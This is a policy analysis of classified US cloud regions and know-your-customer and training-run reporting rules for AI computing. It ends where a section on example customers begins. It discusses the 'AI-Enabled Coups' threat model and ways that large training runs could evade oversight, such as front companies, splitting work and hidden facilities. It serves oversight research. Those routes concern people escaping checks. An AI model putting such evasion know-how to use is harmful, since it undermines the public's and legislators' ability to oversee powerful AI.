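# Classified government cloud regions and know-your-customer rules for AI computing

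## What classified cloud regions are and why cloud customers are checked

A cloud region is a group of data centers, joined by fast private links, from which a company rents out computing power. A classified cloud region is one that the US government has accredited to hold Secret or Top Secret information. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle all run classified regions for US intelligence agencies and the Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War.

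Customers of a classified cloud region can buy services similar to those available to any business outside it. They can buy finished software or infrastructure as a service (IaaS), meaning processing, storage and networks on which they run software they choose. In *Google Distributed Cloud (GDC) & GDC air-gapped appliance*, Palmer (2025), a vice president of Google's public-sector arm, announced that the company's Gemini AI models were available to defense customers at the Secret and Top Secret levels.

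Separately, governments have looked for ways to learn who is using rented computing power to build very large AI models. One is a know-your-customer (KYC) rule, which requires the provider to identify its customers and verify who they are. Another is a training-run report, a notice to a public authority that someone is training a large AI model or is about to.

### How a classified region differs from a commercial one

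Oracle (2024) gives the fullest public account of the separation, in a data sheet for its National Security Regions. These regions connect only to isolated networks that the government specifies, such as SIPRNet, which the Defense Department uses for Secret traffic, and JWICS, which carries Top Secret intelligence. They have no link to the internet or to Oracle's internal networks. A cloud provider normally manages its regions remotely, with engineers in one country restarting machines in another and usage data flowing back to headquarters. Because National Security Regions lack that connection, engineers whom the government has cleared to handle classified information manage them from operations centers dedicated to these regions. The ticketing system for customers' technical problems is also on the classified networks.

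An air-gapped cloud region has no connection to the public internet or to the provider's commercial network. It still needs new software, or it would soon fall behind its commercial counterpart. Oracle routinely moves updates from the lower-classification side to the higher through a cross-domain solution, a guarded gateway between networks of different classification. Data may leave the region only with the customer's authorization and after sanitization, which removes whatever the receiving network may not hold.

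Buildings and staff are separate too. Oracle and Microsoft both say their Top Secret facilities meet ICD 705, the intelligence community's standard for physically secure workspaces. Redmondmag's *Microsoft Azure Government Top Secret* (2021) describes government clouds with their own data centers, their own staff of US citizens, and network fiber separate from Microsoft's commercial fiber. Amazon Web Services (AWS) advertises "complete physical and network isolation" for its Top Secret cloud, with cleared US citizens on call around the clock. Companies wrote most of these descriptions to win business, but the Defense Department's own rules call for much the same separation, so there is little reason to doubt the general picture.

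### Government-only, Secret and Top Secret

Much of what companies sell as "government cloud" is not classified. The Defense Department sorts cloud services by impact level, a rating that combines the sensitivity of the information with the harm that exposing, corrupting or destroying it would cause. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) assesses services against these levels. Its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) defines four, numbered 2, 4, 5 and 6. AWS has approvals at all four, so its regions are a useful example.

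| Level | What it may hold | Who may be a customer | How customers reach it | Amazon's regions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Impact Level 2 | Public and low-sensitivity unclassified information | Anyone the provider sells to | The internet | US East and US West |
| Impact Level 4 | Controlled unclassified information | Governments in the US and their contractors, sometimes other businesses | Defense Department gateways, private links or the internet | GovCloud |
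| Impact Level 5 | More sensitive unclassified information, including unclassified national security systems | Federal agencies and contractors running systems for them | As for Level 4 | GovCloud |
| Impact Level 6 | Information up to Secret | Federal agencies and contractors running Secret systems for them | SIPRNet or other approved circuits | Secret regions |
| No impact level | Top Secret information | Intelligence and defense agencies and their partners | Classified networks | Top Secret regions |

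A region such as GovCloud restricts its clientele, but it holds no classified information and customers can reach it over the internet. The air gap begins at Impact Level 6 (IL6). An IL6 service runs on dedicated machines in buildings approved for classified work, and its computing, storage and management systems all sit inside a closed environment. Only a company under contract to the Defense Department or another federal agency may provide one, so DISA does not consider such a service "commercially available", although it expects the infrastructure to be an exact or close copy of what the company sells everybody else. Within that environment, several agencies can run Secret work on the same physical machines, separated only by software.

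Approval takes two steps. DISA first grants a provisional authorization for a particular service, not for the whole company, so a company with an IL6 authorization for one product may need a new one for the next. An agency that wants to use the service then needs approval from its own authorizing official, the government officer who accepts a system's security risk and permits it to operate.

DISA's guide only covers information up to the Secret level. Intelligence Community Directive 503 (ICD 503), *Intelligence Community Information Environment Risk Management*, governs intelligence systems. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued the current version in October 2024, replacing a 2015 version. The directive covers systems that handle sensitive compartmented information, which is intelligence that requires special access approval on top of a clearance. It also covers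 systems at any classification that are operated by intelligence agencies and are funded mostly by the national intelligence budget.

Under ICD 503, each agency head names one or more authorizing officials, who must be government employees. A security assessor, who cannot also sign the approval, examines the system. The authorizing official then weighs the assessment against mission needs, budget, counterintelligence concerns and civil liberties, among other things, and decides in writing whether the system may operate, with or without conditions. Each classification level requires a separate decision, so approval on a Secret network does not carry over to a Top Secret one. Agencies should accept one another's assessments of a cloud service wherever practical, which spares a provider a full examination for every new intelligence customer.

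When a company advertises that its region meets ICD 503, it means that a government official has accepted the risk of running the region. Oracle also offers its National Security Regions for special access programs, which limit who may know about classified work more strictly than its classification alone would.

### Who runs them, and under which contracts

Amazon opened classified cloud regions well before other providers. ITPro's *AWS launches its second Top Secret region* quotes the company's own chronology, which starts with the unclassified GovCloud in 2011. Top Secret-East followed in 2014 as the first air-gapped commercial cloud accredited for classified work. Amazon added a Secret region in 2017 and later Top Secret-West. In June 2025 it announced a second Secret region, Secret-West, which it hoped to have running by the end of the year, according to Nextgov's *AWS launches second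 secret cloud region for defense, intel customers*. Amazon presented the launch at re:Invent 2025, its annual cloud conference.

Microsoft made its Top Secret cloud generally available on August 16, 2021, and announced it that day in *Azure Government Top Secret now generally available for US national security missions* (2021). The cloud opened with just over 60 services across several widely separated regions. For Secret work, Microsoft has three regions more than 500 miles apart, authorized under both IL6 and ICD 503.

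A company can launch a classified cloud region long before agencies may put secrets in it. Oracle (2020) announced its National Security Regions in September 2020, and Oracle (2023) reported on August 15, 2023, that the intelligence community had authorized them for Top Secret work.

Google came last, with a somewhat different product, parts of which fit the term "region" only loosely. Palmer's *Google Public Sector achieves Top Secret and Secret cloud authorization* announced approval for Top Secret and Secret intelligence work and for Top Secret defense work, which SiliconANGLE (2024) reported on April 9, 2024. IL6 authorization followed in May 2025. The platform, Google Distributed Cloud, can run in data centers that Google manages, but SiliconANGLE describes it as a miniature version of Google Cloud that organizations install in their own data centers. A portable model in a rugged case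 can stay disconnected indefinitely.

Other companies sell software at these levels, but very few rent out the underlying machines. An older snapshot of the Defense Department's list of authorized services, on the DoD Cyber Exchange website, included the data-analysis company Palantir and the legal-software company Casepoint at IL6, but only for finished software. Only Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google had IL6 entries that included IaaS, and Google's was then a permit for testing.

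Agencies buy through a handful of large contracts. The CIA signed the first, the $600 million Commercial Cloud Services (C2S) contract, with Amazon alone in 2013 to serve the intelligence agencies. In November 2020 it followed with Commercial Cloud Enterprise (C2E), under which Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and IBM compete for individual orders at classifications up to Top Secret. Washington Technology's *CIA makes awards for intelligence community's next massive cloud contract* (2020) gives the term as 15 years. The CIA had earlier indicated a value in the "tens of billions" of dollars, but Nextgov's *CIA Awards Secret Multibillion-Dollar Cloud Contract* (2020) noted that the agency had not published the contract or the procurement documents at the time of the award.

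The Defense Department's equivalent is the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability. DISA records its award to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle on December 7, 2022. Copp and O'Brien (2022) put its value at $9 billion and say it covers unclassified, Secret and Top Secret data. The department wants the contract's successor to reach beyond the four big providers, according to *Pentagon to solicit entrants for next giant cloud-service contract vehicle* (Wakeman, 2026). By September 2026, DISA was asking for offers on a contract worth up to $21.6 billion, according to *DISA Seeks Offers for $21.6B JWCC UCM Core Cloud IDIQ* (Edwards, 2026).

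The range of users widened in 2026. On June 30 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, announced a cloud environment built with Amazon for Secret/Restricted Data. Restricted Data is a separate legal category that covers the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons. NNSA (2026) calls this the first cloud environment with enterprise authorization for such data, and plans to use it for its part in the Genesis Mission, a federal program that applies AI to scientific research.

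Amazon also opened its Secret cloud to contractors for their own classified work. Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads* names the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman as the first defense contractor to use it, and lists research institutions among the organizations that qualify. These organizations must all belong to the National Industrial Security Program, through which the government clears private organizations to hold classified information.

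### Why a provider would check its customers

In accreditation, a government official checks whether a cloud company can keep the customer's secrets. Under a KYC rule, the company checks the customer on the government's behalf.

Customer checks for cloud computing are modeled on banking. American banks must verify the identity of people who open accounts so that criminals cannot move money anonymously. Bank regulators call the written procedure a customer identification program. The Commerce Department borrowed the term for a 2024 proposed rule that would require US providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) to verify the identity of their foreign customers.

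The case for applying customer checks to AI rests on hardware. Algorithms and training data are easy to copy and hard to track, but developers train the largest models on expensive physical chips. A large training run needs many thousands of these chips working together for weeks or months, and few firms rent them out in such numbers. A developer that does not own enough chips has to go to one of those firms, which will already have a contract, a source of payment and a record of how many machines the customer took and for how long. The firm can ask for proof of identity before granting access, and it can withdraw access later. This matters most for buyers abroad, since someone whom export controls prevent from buying advanced chips might otherwise rent them.

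Customer checks have gaps. A developer with its own data center has no provider to check it. A front company with its paperwork in order will pass a check that looks only at the name on the account, so providers also need to check who owns and controls the customer. A customer can also split its work among several providers so that none of them sees all of it, although training one model across distant sites is harder than training it in one place.

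A provider can complete a KYC check without learning what the customer will use the chips for. If a university rents 20,000 chips for two months, the provider can establish that the university exists, who signed for it and who is paying. It may still not know whether the chips are simulating the climate or training a language model, because IaaS customers choose their own software. Reporting a training run requires knowing that the work is AI training, how large it is, and who is responsible for the resulting model, and an identity check does not supply these facts. The developer knows all of them and the provider may know little, so a legislature or agency can reasonably put the reporting duty on the developer instead.

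Identity records and reports also differ in who receives the information. A provider can keep identity records in its own files and produce them only when an investigator asks, so public authorities don't routinely see them, whereas a report always goes to an authority. Who the customer is, what the customer is running, and who is told are therefore separate questions, and a rule can settle any one of them without settling the others.

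### What 10^26 operations means

Several US rules have set the threshold for reporting large training runs at 10^26 operations. An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The threshold applies to the total number of operations in a training run, not the number per second, so a small cluster can reach it if it runs for long enough.

For the kind of model behind today's chatbots, there is a standard approximation:

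total operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text on which it trains. The 6 comes from the way training works. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, and in about twice as much arithmetic while the training software works out how to correct the error. A model with 500 billion parameters would therefore cross the line after about 33 trillion tokens, because 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13) comes to about 10^26. (In models that use only part of the network for each token, only the active parameters count.)

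The total of 10^26 operations can also be expressed in chips and time. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip that went on sale in 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the numerical precision common in training. Training runs achieve perhaps 40 percent of that, or 4 × 10^14. At that rate, a single chip would need 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or almost 8,000 years, to perform 10^26 operations. About 29,000 chips would need 100 days. Newer chips are faster, so fewer would be needed.

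President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's 2025 law on frontier AI also uses 10^26 to define the models it covers. Rule-makers like this measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. It is still a rough proxy for ability, because developers can get the same ability from fewer operations as training methods improve. A model just under the threshold may be more capable than an older one well over it.

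Two questions remain about classified cloud regions. Can duties to identify customers and report large training runs apply inside them? And if someone trained a very large AI model there, who would be able to see it?

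## Three views on whether classified regions escape oversight

Little published work discusses cloud oversight and classified computing together. Writers who want cloud providers to check their AI customers focus on commercial clouds. Those who worry about secret government AI mostly discuss how agencies use it and say little about where it is trained. Still, three positions on classified cloud regions follow fairly directly from existing arguments about related questions. One is that exempting these regions would leave out a developer as powerful as any company. Another is that an exemption would lose nothing, because the government already knows everyone inside. The third is that the law may have a gap, but the regions are too small for it to matter.

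### The gap is real

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, made a detailed early case for KYC checks on AI computing. They wanted the checks to apply only above a threshold of total operations, set at first near the amount used for GPT-4 or Claude 2, two leading models of the time. A provider could apply the threshold without looking at the customer's code or data, because it already counts chip-hours for billing, and multiplying chip-hours by the chip's top speed gives an upper estimate of the operations performed. The provider would set warnings at, say, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold and cut off anyone who reached it without passing the checks.

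The checks would cover the customer's legal identity and its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who controls the company or owns at least a quarter of it. The customer would also describe in general terms what it wanted the computing power for. The provider would keep records and watch for usage that did not fit the description, but it would report to the Commerce Department only those customers who matched the government's "high-risk" profile. Most of the suggested risk factors concern foreign connections, such as being on the Entity List (the US government's trade blacklist) or having board members with ties to a country of concern, but one is a request for much more computing power than developers normally use for the most advanced models.

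US agencies never appear as customers in this proposal. The government writes the rules and receives the reports, and the Defense Department's only role is to advise Commerce on meeting national security needs. Egan and Heim do leave open whether the scheme should cover large technology companies that train models on their own machines. They thought it could be desirable for these companies to keep similar records, and that the president would probably have to grant Commerce new authority to require it. An agency training a model in a region reserved for government work looks much like this case. Egan and Heim don't propose extending the scheme to agencies, but doing so would fit their aims. They wanted to stop foreign militaries from renting American chips, get early warning of sudden advances, and find out who was working at the frontier. An agency that carried out a 10^26 training run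 would be working at the frontier, but commercial providers' records would not include it.

An obvious objection is that the scheme exists to inform the government, which would presumably know about its own training run. To answer this, someone who believes in the gap has to show that the government also needs watching and shouldn't be treated as a single observer.

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues that using AI in classified national security decisions makes those decisions harder to oversee. Deeks made the argument in a 2025 book and summarized it in a Just Security essay, *The Double Black Box*. The outer box is national security decision-making, which classification hides from most of the people who would normally check it. The inner box is the AI system, whose users and even programmers often cannot tell why it gave a particular answer. Together, they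 make it harder for Congress, the courts, inspectors general and executive branch lawyers to judge whether a decision was lawful or sensible, and the officials who make the decision do not fully understand it either. Deeks worries that secrecy leads to sloppiness and groupthink that outsiders might catch, but does not assume that the officials mean harm.

Deeks wants Congress to require reports on the executive's use of national security AI, and would also like less traditional overseers to help, including foreign allies, state governments and technology companies. Companies can help because the government depends on their expertise or infrastructure. A company that runs a classified cloud region fits that description well, although the essay discusses neither such regions nor training runs.

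In *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, a review of Deeks's book, Patel (2025) doubts that companies will restrain anybody. AI companies have been pressing the government to adopt their products, and Deeks concedes that their involvement makes the problem worse in some ways, since they may be careless about training data or misstate how well a system works. Patel, who works on national security at the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, also questions the reporting proposal, which Deeks models on the reports that Congress receives about covert action and the use of force. Those reporting rules were designed for discrete events, whereas AI that supports commanders on a battlefield may run around the clock. This objection is much weaker for reports on training runs, which have a start, an end and a measurable size. Deeks's proposal may therefore suit training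 better than many of the uses it was written for.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) covers officials who mean harm, whom Deeks does not consider. It examines how a small group, or one person, could use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. Its scenarios involve AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, far beyond what existed when the paper was written. One danger it describes is exclusive access, where a few people control such systems and nobody else knows how capable the systems are. A head of state or a military leader might demand that access on national security grounds, and employees would find it hard to refuse. A government might also merge all frontier development into a single project for security, leaving no rival developer with the skill to check its work.

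Davidson and colleagues want developers to disclose who is using AI systems, for what, and with how much computing power, especially in military work and AI research. Where publishing this information would endanger national security, they still want it shared with executive officials, legislators from every major party, expert bodies and a significant number of the project's own staff. They add in a footnote that projects inside government may not inform the legislature by default, so legislators should ask for the information and compel its release if necessary. Their argument is about AI projects in general, but a classified cloud region would be a natural place for a secret one.

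Together these arguments make a stronger case than any of them alone. In a commercial cloud, the developer, the provider and the public authority are separate organizations, and each has some reason to notice if another misbehaves. In a classified region, the executive branch may be the developer, and it also decides who may know about the work and runs the department to which a provider would report. If the law exempts the region, the contractor's cleared staff may be the only people outside the executive branch who know about a training run there, and they are not allowed to discuss it.

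This argument concerns who is told, and it does not support a customer identification program inside a classified region. Nobody doubts who the customer is, and a report to the Commerce Department would only move information from one part of the executive branch to another. Someone persuaded by Deeks or by Davidson and colleagues should want reports to go to legislators or independent auditors.

### There is nothing to close

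The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, announced a proposal in January 2024 to require cloud providers to identify their customers. In BIS's *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024), Alan Estevez, then the under secretary in charge, said the rule put "foreign malicious cyber actors on notice". Officials were concerned that hackers and hostile governments could rent American machines under false names to attack American targets or train large AI models. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer* explains that providers would have to keep track of every customer's identity but verify the identities of foreign customers only.

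Successive administrations have kept the same aim, and none of the measures described here was designed to find out what the CIA is doing. The 2024 proposal carried out an order that President Trump had signed in January 2021, at the end of his first term, and President Biden's 2023 order on AI added the part about training. In November 2026 BIS (2026) issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips to stop buyers from getting around export controls by using data centers in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's summary, the rule requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China.

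A hidden foreign user also could not easily get into a classified region. The customers are agencies or cleared contractors, and the people who log in hold individual clearances. Egan and Heim list facts a provider should collect, including proof of incorporation and the names of directors and beneficial owners. A federal agency has none of these, and the government examines a contractor's ownership before granting it a clearance. A KYC check by Amazon or Oracle would repeat the government's work with fewer powers to investigate.

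People who hold this view can also argue that wider reporting would do harm. This argument is a reconstruction from general counterintelligence reasoning, because the debate over the 2024 proposal was mainly about commercial clouds. A useful report on a training run would include the agency, the site, the size of the run and its expected end date. A foreign intelligence service could use those facts to estimate the model's capability and when it would be ready, and to choose which building to attack and whose staff to recruit. Each additional office that received the report would give spies another place to steal it from. A central register would be worse, because one theft would reveal every program. For a special access program, even the existence of training might be secret.

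Officials take the threat of foreign espionage seriously. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that President Trump told national security agencies in a June 2026 memo to work more closely with AI companies and to protect frontier models, and the data centers behind them, from foreign adversaries. After spying allegations involving the chip company Nvidia that November, military investigators said they were helping companies guard against foreign spies, but some executives said the help was often one-sided (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington’s defenses against tech espionage*).

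Industry has complained about the cost and usefulness of the 2024 proposal, which drew nearly 500 comments. According to Friedman, in *BSA’s Commerce Comments Address Reducing Costs for IaaS Providers*, Amazon Web Services raised security problems with the requirements, and BSA, a software trade group, asked for a narrower rule focused on foreign ownership. In a joint letter, CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024), several trade associations predicted that customer identification would do little for national security and would divert effort from effective measures. They also feared that reports on large AI models would make customers trust American providers less.

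The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) thought that good cybersecurity practice would deter abuse better than identity checks. The proposed regulation similarly allowed that a provider might earn an exemption from customer identification by running a program to detect and deter abuse of its service. When the Institute for Security and Technology, a research group, commented on the proposal, it was studying how providers could do this jointly. Most of these commenters represented companies that would have had to pay for compliance. Their complaints only partly apply to classified regions. If identity checks add little security in a commercial cloud, they add even less in a region where the government has already vetted everyone. But customers' trust in American providers is a commercial concern and matters little to an agency that cannot take its Top Secret work to a foreign competitor.

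The case for leaving things alone is very strong on the question of who the customer is, but weaker on the other two questions. Knowing which agency is the customer does not reveal what it is running. The danger from spies is a reason to keep reports classified and limit who receives them, but it does not justify having no reports. Deeks points out that Congress already receives reports on offensive cyber operations and secret surveillance, which foreign spies would also want. The two sides are closer here than they first appear, since Davidson and colleagues also say that military capabilities should not be shared widely. They want several government bodies to oversee these capabilities, but only a small number of people to see the details.

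### The gap is too small to matter

Someone could accept everything Deeks says about secrecy and still think classified cloud regions are the wrong place to look for AI computing that escapes oversight. No prominent author seems to have made this argument, so the version below is reconstructed from facts about the cost of frontier AI.

Davidson and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, project that the cost of developing a frontier model will grow 2.5 times a year, and that the largest training run will cost more than a billion dollars by the start of 2027. The data centers cost far more. Smith (2026), in *NVIDIA Eyes $250B Guarantee for OpenAI Lease*, reports that in July 2026 Nvidia was negotiating a guarantee of roughly $250 billion so that OpenAI could lease a single data center campus in Ohio. That figure excluded Nvidia's chips, which OpenAI might buy in a separate deal worth up to $350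 billion. The Defense Department's next big cloud contract has a ceiling of $21.6 billion, less than a tenth of the guarantee. The contract covers purchases of cloud services, while the guarantee covers construction debt and a lease, but a difference that large suggests that private companies, rather than the Defense Department, are building for frontier training.

Agencies may also have little reason to train such a model from scratch. Google already offers its Gemini models at the Secret and Top Secret levels. An agency can have a company train a model in a commercial data center, then bring it into the classified region and fine-tune it there on classified data. Fine-tuning usually takes a tiny fraction of the computing power used for the original training. If agencies work this way, the large training run takes place in a commercial data center, where the ordinary rules apply.

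A government that wanted to do the whole job in secret would also need a very large building and power supply, which satellites can photograph. On this view, the law may well have a gap, but nobody could use it without attracting attention.

The weakest part of the case is the assumption that classified capacity will stay small. In July 2026 CoreWeave, which rents chips to the largest AI developers, agreed with the defense contractor Leidos to put its AI cloud inside secure facilities for intelligence and defense agencies, with Leidos handling the accreditation and secure design. Constantin (2026) writes in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* that "The constraint is not chips but clearance." If that is right, capacity could grow quickly once clearance is granted. That growth would not necessarily allow anyone to train a frontier model there. The announcement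 describes putting a platform into accredited buildings, and an agency can run finished models on far fewer chips than it would need to train one.

Reaching the threshold also costs much less than competing at the frontier. The earlier example of 29,000 H100 chips running for 100 days would use roughly 70 million chip-hours and cost about $210 million at an illustrative price of $3 per chip-hour. Secure facilities would raise the cost, but agencies have already signed contracts large enough to cover even a multiple of that sum. So a region might be far too small to compete with OpenAI but still large enough to cross the 10^26 threshold.

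Improvements in training methods also weaken this view. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, matching today's best model two years from now would take about a ninth as much computing power. A small region would remain behind the frontier, but it could still produce models that would have alarmed people a little earlier. Moreover, a few officials with exclusive access to a very capable model could misuse it in a classified region even if a company had trained it elsewhere.

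### Where the views part

Part of the disagreement is about what the rules legally cover. A duty may fall on the provider, the developer or both, and its wording may or may not cover work done for the state. Everyone could agree that a particular rule exempts classified regions and still disagree about whether it should. Ownership of the hardware also matters, because a rule that applies only to providers would not cover a training run on an agency's own supercomputer but could cover an identical run in a rented region. If the developer in a classified region is a private AI company under contract, a duty on developers might apply to it even where a duty on providers does not.

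Computing power matters most to those who think the gap is small. The relevant measure is the number of suitable chips that a customer can link together for one job, not the total across all agencies and sites. For people who see a real gap, classified regions need only enough capacity for a model that would worry them, even if the regions don't rival the biggest commercial campuses. They may set that level well below the frontier.

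Even in a commercial cloud, it is uncertain how much the company can see. Egan and Heim point out that a provider knows how a customer's chips are networked and how long they run, which can suggest training. But confidentiality terms bar the provider from looking at the work itself, and some services encrypt it so that the provider cannot. Heim and other co-authors examined the same question in 2024. In a classified region, the billing records and the engineers who understand them may also be behind the air gap. If only a few cleared employees can tell that a large training run is under way, and they may not tell their own executives, it is hard to say that the company knows.

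Some official has signed each contract, so those who see no gap to close are plainly right that the government knows its customers in that sense. But such knowledge can be narrow, as Deeks explained on a podcast from Lawfare, a national security law publication. A Justice Department lawyer with a case about nuclear secrets will get clearance for those secrets, but not for a counterterrorism operation elsewhere. Similarly, an official could hold a Top Secret clearance and never learn that another agency was training a model. Identity checks need only one informed official, but oversight depends heavily on whether an inspector general or a congressional committee would also find out.

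If all of these fail, the last resort is detection from outside. Egan and Heim cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide with a capacity above 10 megawatts, which they considered enough for a large training run in 2023. Only a minority of them held AI chips, and nobody knew exactly how many. A new campus the size of a small town would stand out among them, but a secure hall within an existing complex might not. A satellite image of the hall's roof would also not show whether the chips inside were training a model, running one or simulating a nuclear explosion.

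## Whether customer-identification rules reach a classified region

No US regulation now in force requires cloud providers to run a customer identification program, in a classified region or anywhere else. The closest thing is the Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal, which never became a final rule. If Commerce had adopted it as written, a classified region would have been a regulated product, but almost all customers there would have been excluded at the first step because they are American. Allied governments are foreign, but the proposal might still not have covered the regions they use, depending on which company runs each one.

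### The 2021 order and the unfinished rule

The proposal stems from *Executive Order 13984* (2021), which gave Commerce 180 days to propose regulations requiring US providers to verify the identity of any foreign person who obtains an IaaS account. The regulations were meant to help investigators trace foreign hackers, who could rent a server, attack from it and move to another before investigators obtained the provider's records. Hackers who bought through a foreign reseller were even harder to trace.

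Two parts of the order are relevant to classified work. Its definition of malicious cyber activity excludes anything that US law authorizes, so it doesn't cover an American agency's authorized hacking of a foreign target from rented machines. Its closing provisions say that nothing in the order "prohibits or otherwise restricts authorized intelligence, military, law enforcement" or other national security activities. This protects agencies from interference, but it doesn't clearly exempt the cloud companies that serve them, because a company can check a customer's identity without restricting intelligence work. An agency would have a stronger case for an exemption if the check itself harmed its work, for example by leaving an unclassified record of a secret customer.

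Commerce missed the deadline by well over two years. It asked for comments in September 2021, received 21, and published the full proposal on January 29, 2024, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024; RIN 0694-AJ35). The comment period closed on April 29, 2024, and the bureau expected to require compliance within a year of a final rule.

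No final rule followed, and the proposal seems not to have been formally withdrawn. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), a law firm's survey of the bureau's work from January 2025 through June 2026, does not mention it. The survey does describe a "Know Your Customer" form in a January 2025 rule that is still in effect, but that rule concerns companies that design, manufacture and package advanced chips, not chip rental.

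The legal basis for most of the proposal survives. A presidential message to the current Congress, printed as U.S. *House Document 119-13*, describes the national emergency behind the 2021 order as continuing. Commerce could therefore still finish the rule, although after almost three years it might prefer to start again. The duty to make foreign resellers check their customers might need a new legal basis, because it rested largely on President Biden's 2023 AI order, which President Trump revoked.

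### What counts as a regulated product

The proposal gives IaaS its usual meaning, and the definition does not depend on an internet connection or on how sensitive the customer's data is. It covers both physical machines dedicated to one customer and portions of shared machines. A US IaaS product is one that a US person owns or that operates on US territory, and a US provider is any US person that offers IaaS. The classified regions that Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle run in the United States clearly meet these definitions.

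The requirement that a service be "offered to a consumer" probably does not exclude one open only to agencies and cleared contractors. The Bureau of Industry and Security left "consumer" undefined and used it for whoever runs software on the rented machines. It also called its definition "expansive" and wanted it to cover a broad range of services. A provider might still argue otherwise, since DISA does not consider IL6 services commercially available.

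An agency that sends questions to Google's Gemini models at the Secret level is using finished software that Google chose, so that service alone would not count as IaaS. Renting bare machines and training a model on them would.

Some of Google's air-gapped installations may fall outside the rules for another reason. IaaS customers typically don't manage the underlying hardware, and the bureau said the definition covers services in which a third party provides access to that hardware. An agency that owns the machines, keeps them in its own building and runs them with its own staff has bought equipment and software rather than rented them.

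### Who would be checked

A customer is the individual or entity that contracts with the provider for an account. The provider would first have to find out whether the customer is a US person. US persons are citizens, lawful permanent residents, entities organized under US law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States, such as a French student living in Boston. Every other customer is a foreign customer.

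The provider would also have to identify the customer's beneficial owners, who are individuals who exercise substantial control over the customer or who own or control at least 25 percent of it. If the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons, the customer-identification rules would stop applying to the account. The provider would have to use "reasonable due diligence" to establish the identity of anyone claiming to be a US person.

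The bureau was inconsistent about how much information Americans would have to provide. In the preamble, which explains the proposal, it wanted the same minimum from every prospective customer: name, address, means and source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers, and the internet protocol (IP) addresses used to reach the account. The regulatory text, which would have had the force of law, lists that minimum only for foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. A provider would need only enough information from Americans to establish that they are American.

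This discrepancy is a nuisance for most companies, but it is more serious for an intelligence agency, whose payment source and network addresses could themselves be classified. Under the preamble's version, a provider would have had to collect that information for a compliance program that Commerce can ask to have audited. A final rule would need to resolve the discrepancy, and the regulatory text is the safer version for classified customers.

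The provider would verify a foreign customer's identity before opening an account, using documents, other evidence or both, and would have to plan for cases where it could not. It would keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it, and would have to restrict access to employees who needed to see them. Each year, Commerce would receive a certification describing the provider's methods, along with figures such as the number of foreign accounts still unverified, but it would not routinely receive the customer records. Violations could bring civil or criminal penalties.

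The White House order also lets the secretary of commerce exempt any provider, or any type of account or customer, from the requirements after consulting the attorney general, the secretaries of defense and homeland security, and the director of national intelligence. The secretary could easily use this power to exempt all classified accounts, and some of the officials consulted lead the agencies that would want that exemption.

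The bureau's version is stricter because it ties exemptions to security practices that deter abuse. The bureau kept the power to exempt a type of account, but the detailed procedure covers only requests that providers make for themselves or their foreign resellers. Even if a request succeeded, the proposal's separate requirement to report training runs would still apply.

### Whether a government is an "entity"

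These definitions all depend on the word "person", which means an individual or an entity. An entity is a "partnership, association, trust, joint venture, corporation, group, subgroup, or other organization". The list does not mention governments. If a government is not an entity, it cannot be a customer, and the proposal would not cover its accounts.

An intelligence agency is an organization in the everyday sense, and the drafters may have thought of governments this way too. They defined a foreign jurisdiction as a place where "any person or group of persons" exercises sovereign authority, which treats the people in charge as a kind of group. But everything listed before "other organization" is usually private, and courts often read a general term at the end of a list in light of the items before it. The bureau has also named governments explicitly when it wanted to include them, as in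 its main export regulations, which define a person to include any government or government agency.

Two Supreme Court decisions suggest that the answer could differ for American and foreign governments. In *Return Mail v. Postal Service* (2019), the court held that a federal agency was not a "person" entitled to use a procedure for challenging patents, relying on a longstanding presumption that the word excludes the federal government. In *Pfizer v. Government of India* (1978), it held that a foreign government was a "person" that could sue under American antitrust law. Neither case involved this definition, and both depended partly on the statute's purpose. The purpose of the customer-identification rules supports the same distinction, because Commerce wanted to expose foreign states that rent American machines. It would be odd to exempt a foreign intelligence service that rented them under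 its own name.

The better reading is therefore that a foreign government is an entity and a US agency probably is not. Whether the agency is an entity makes no practical difference, as the first of the four customers below shows.

### An agency, an AI company and a contractor

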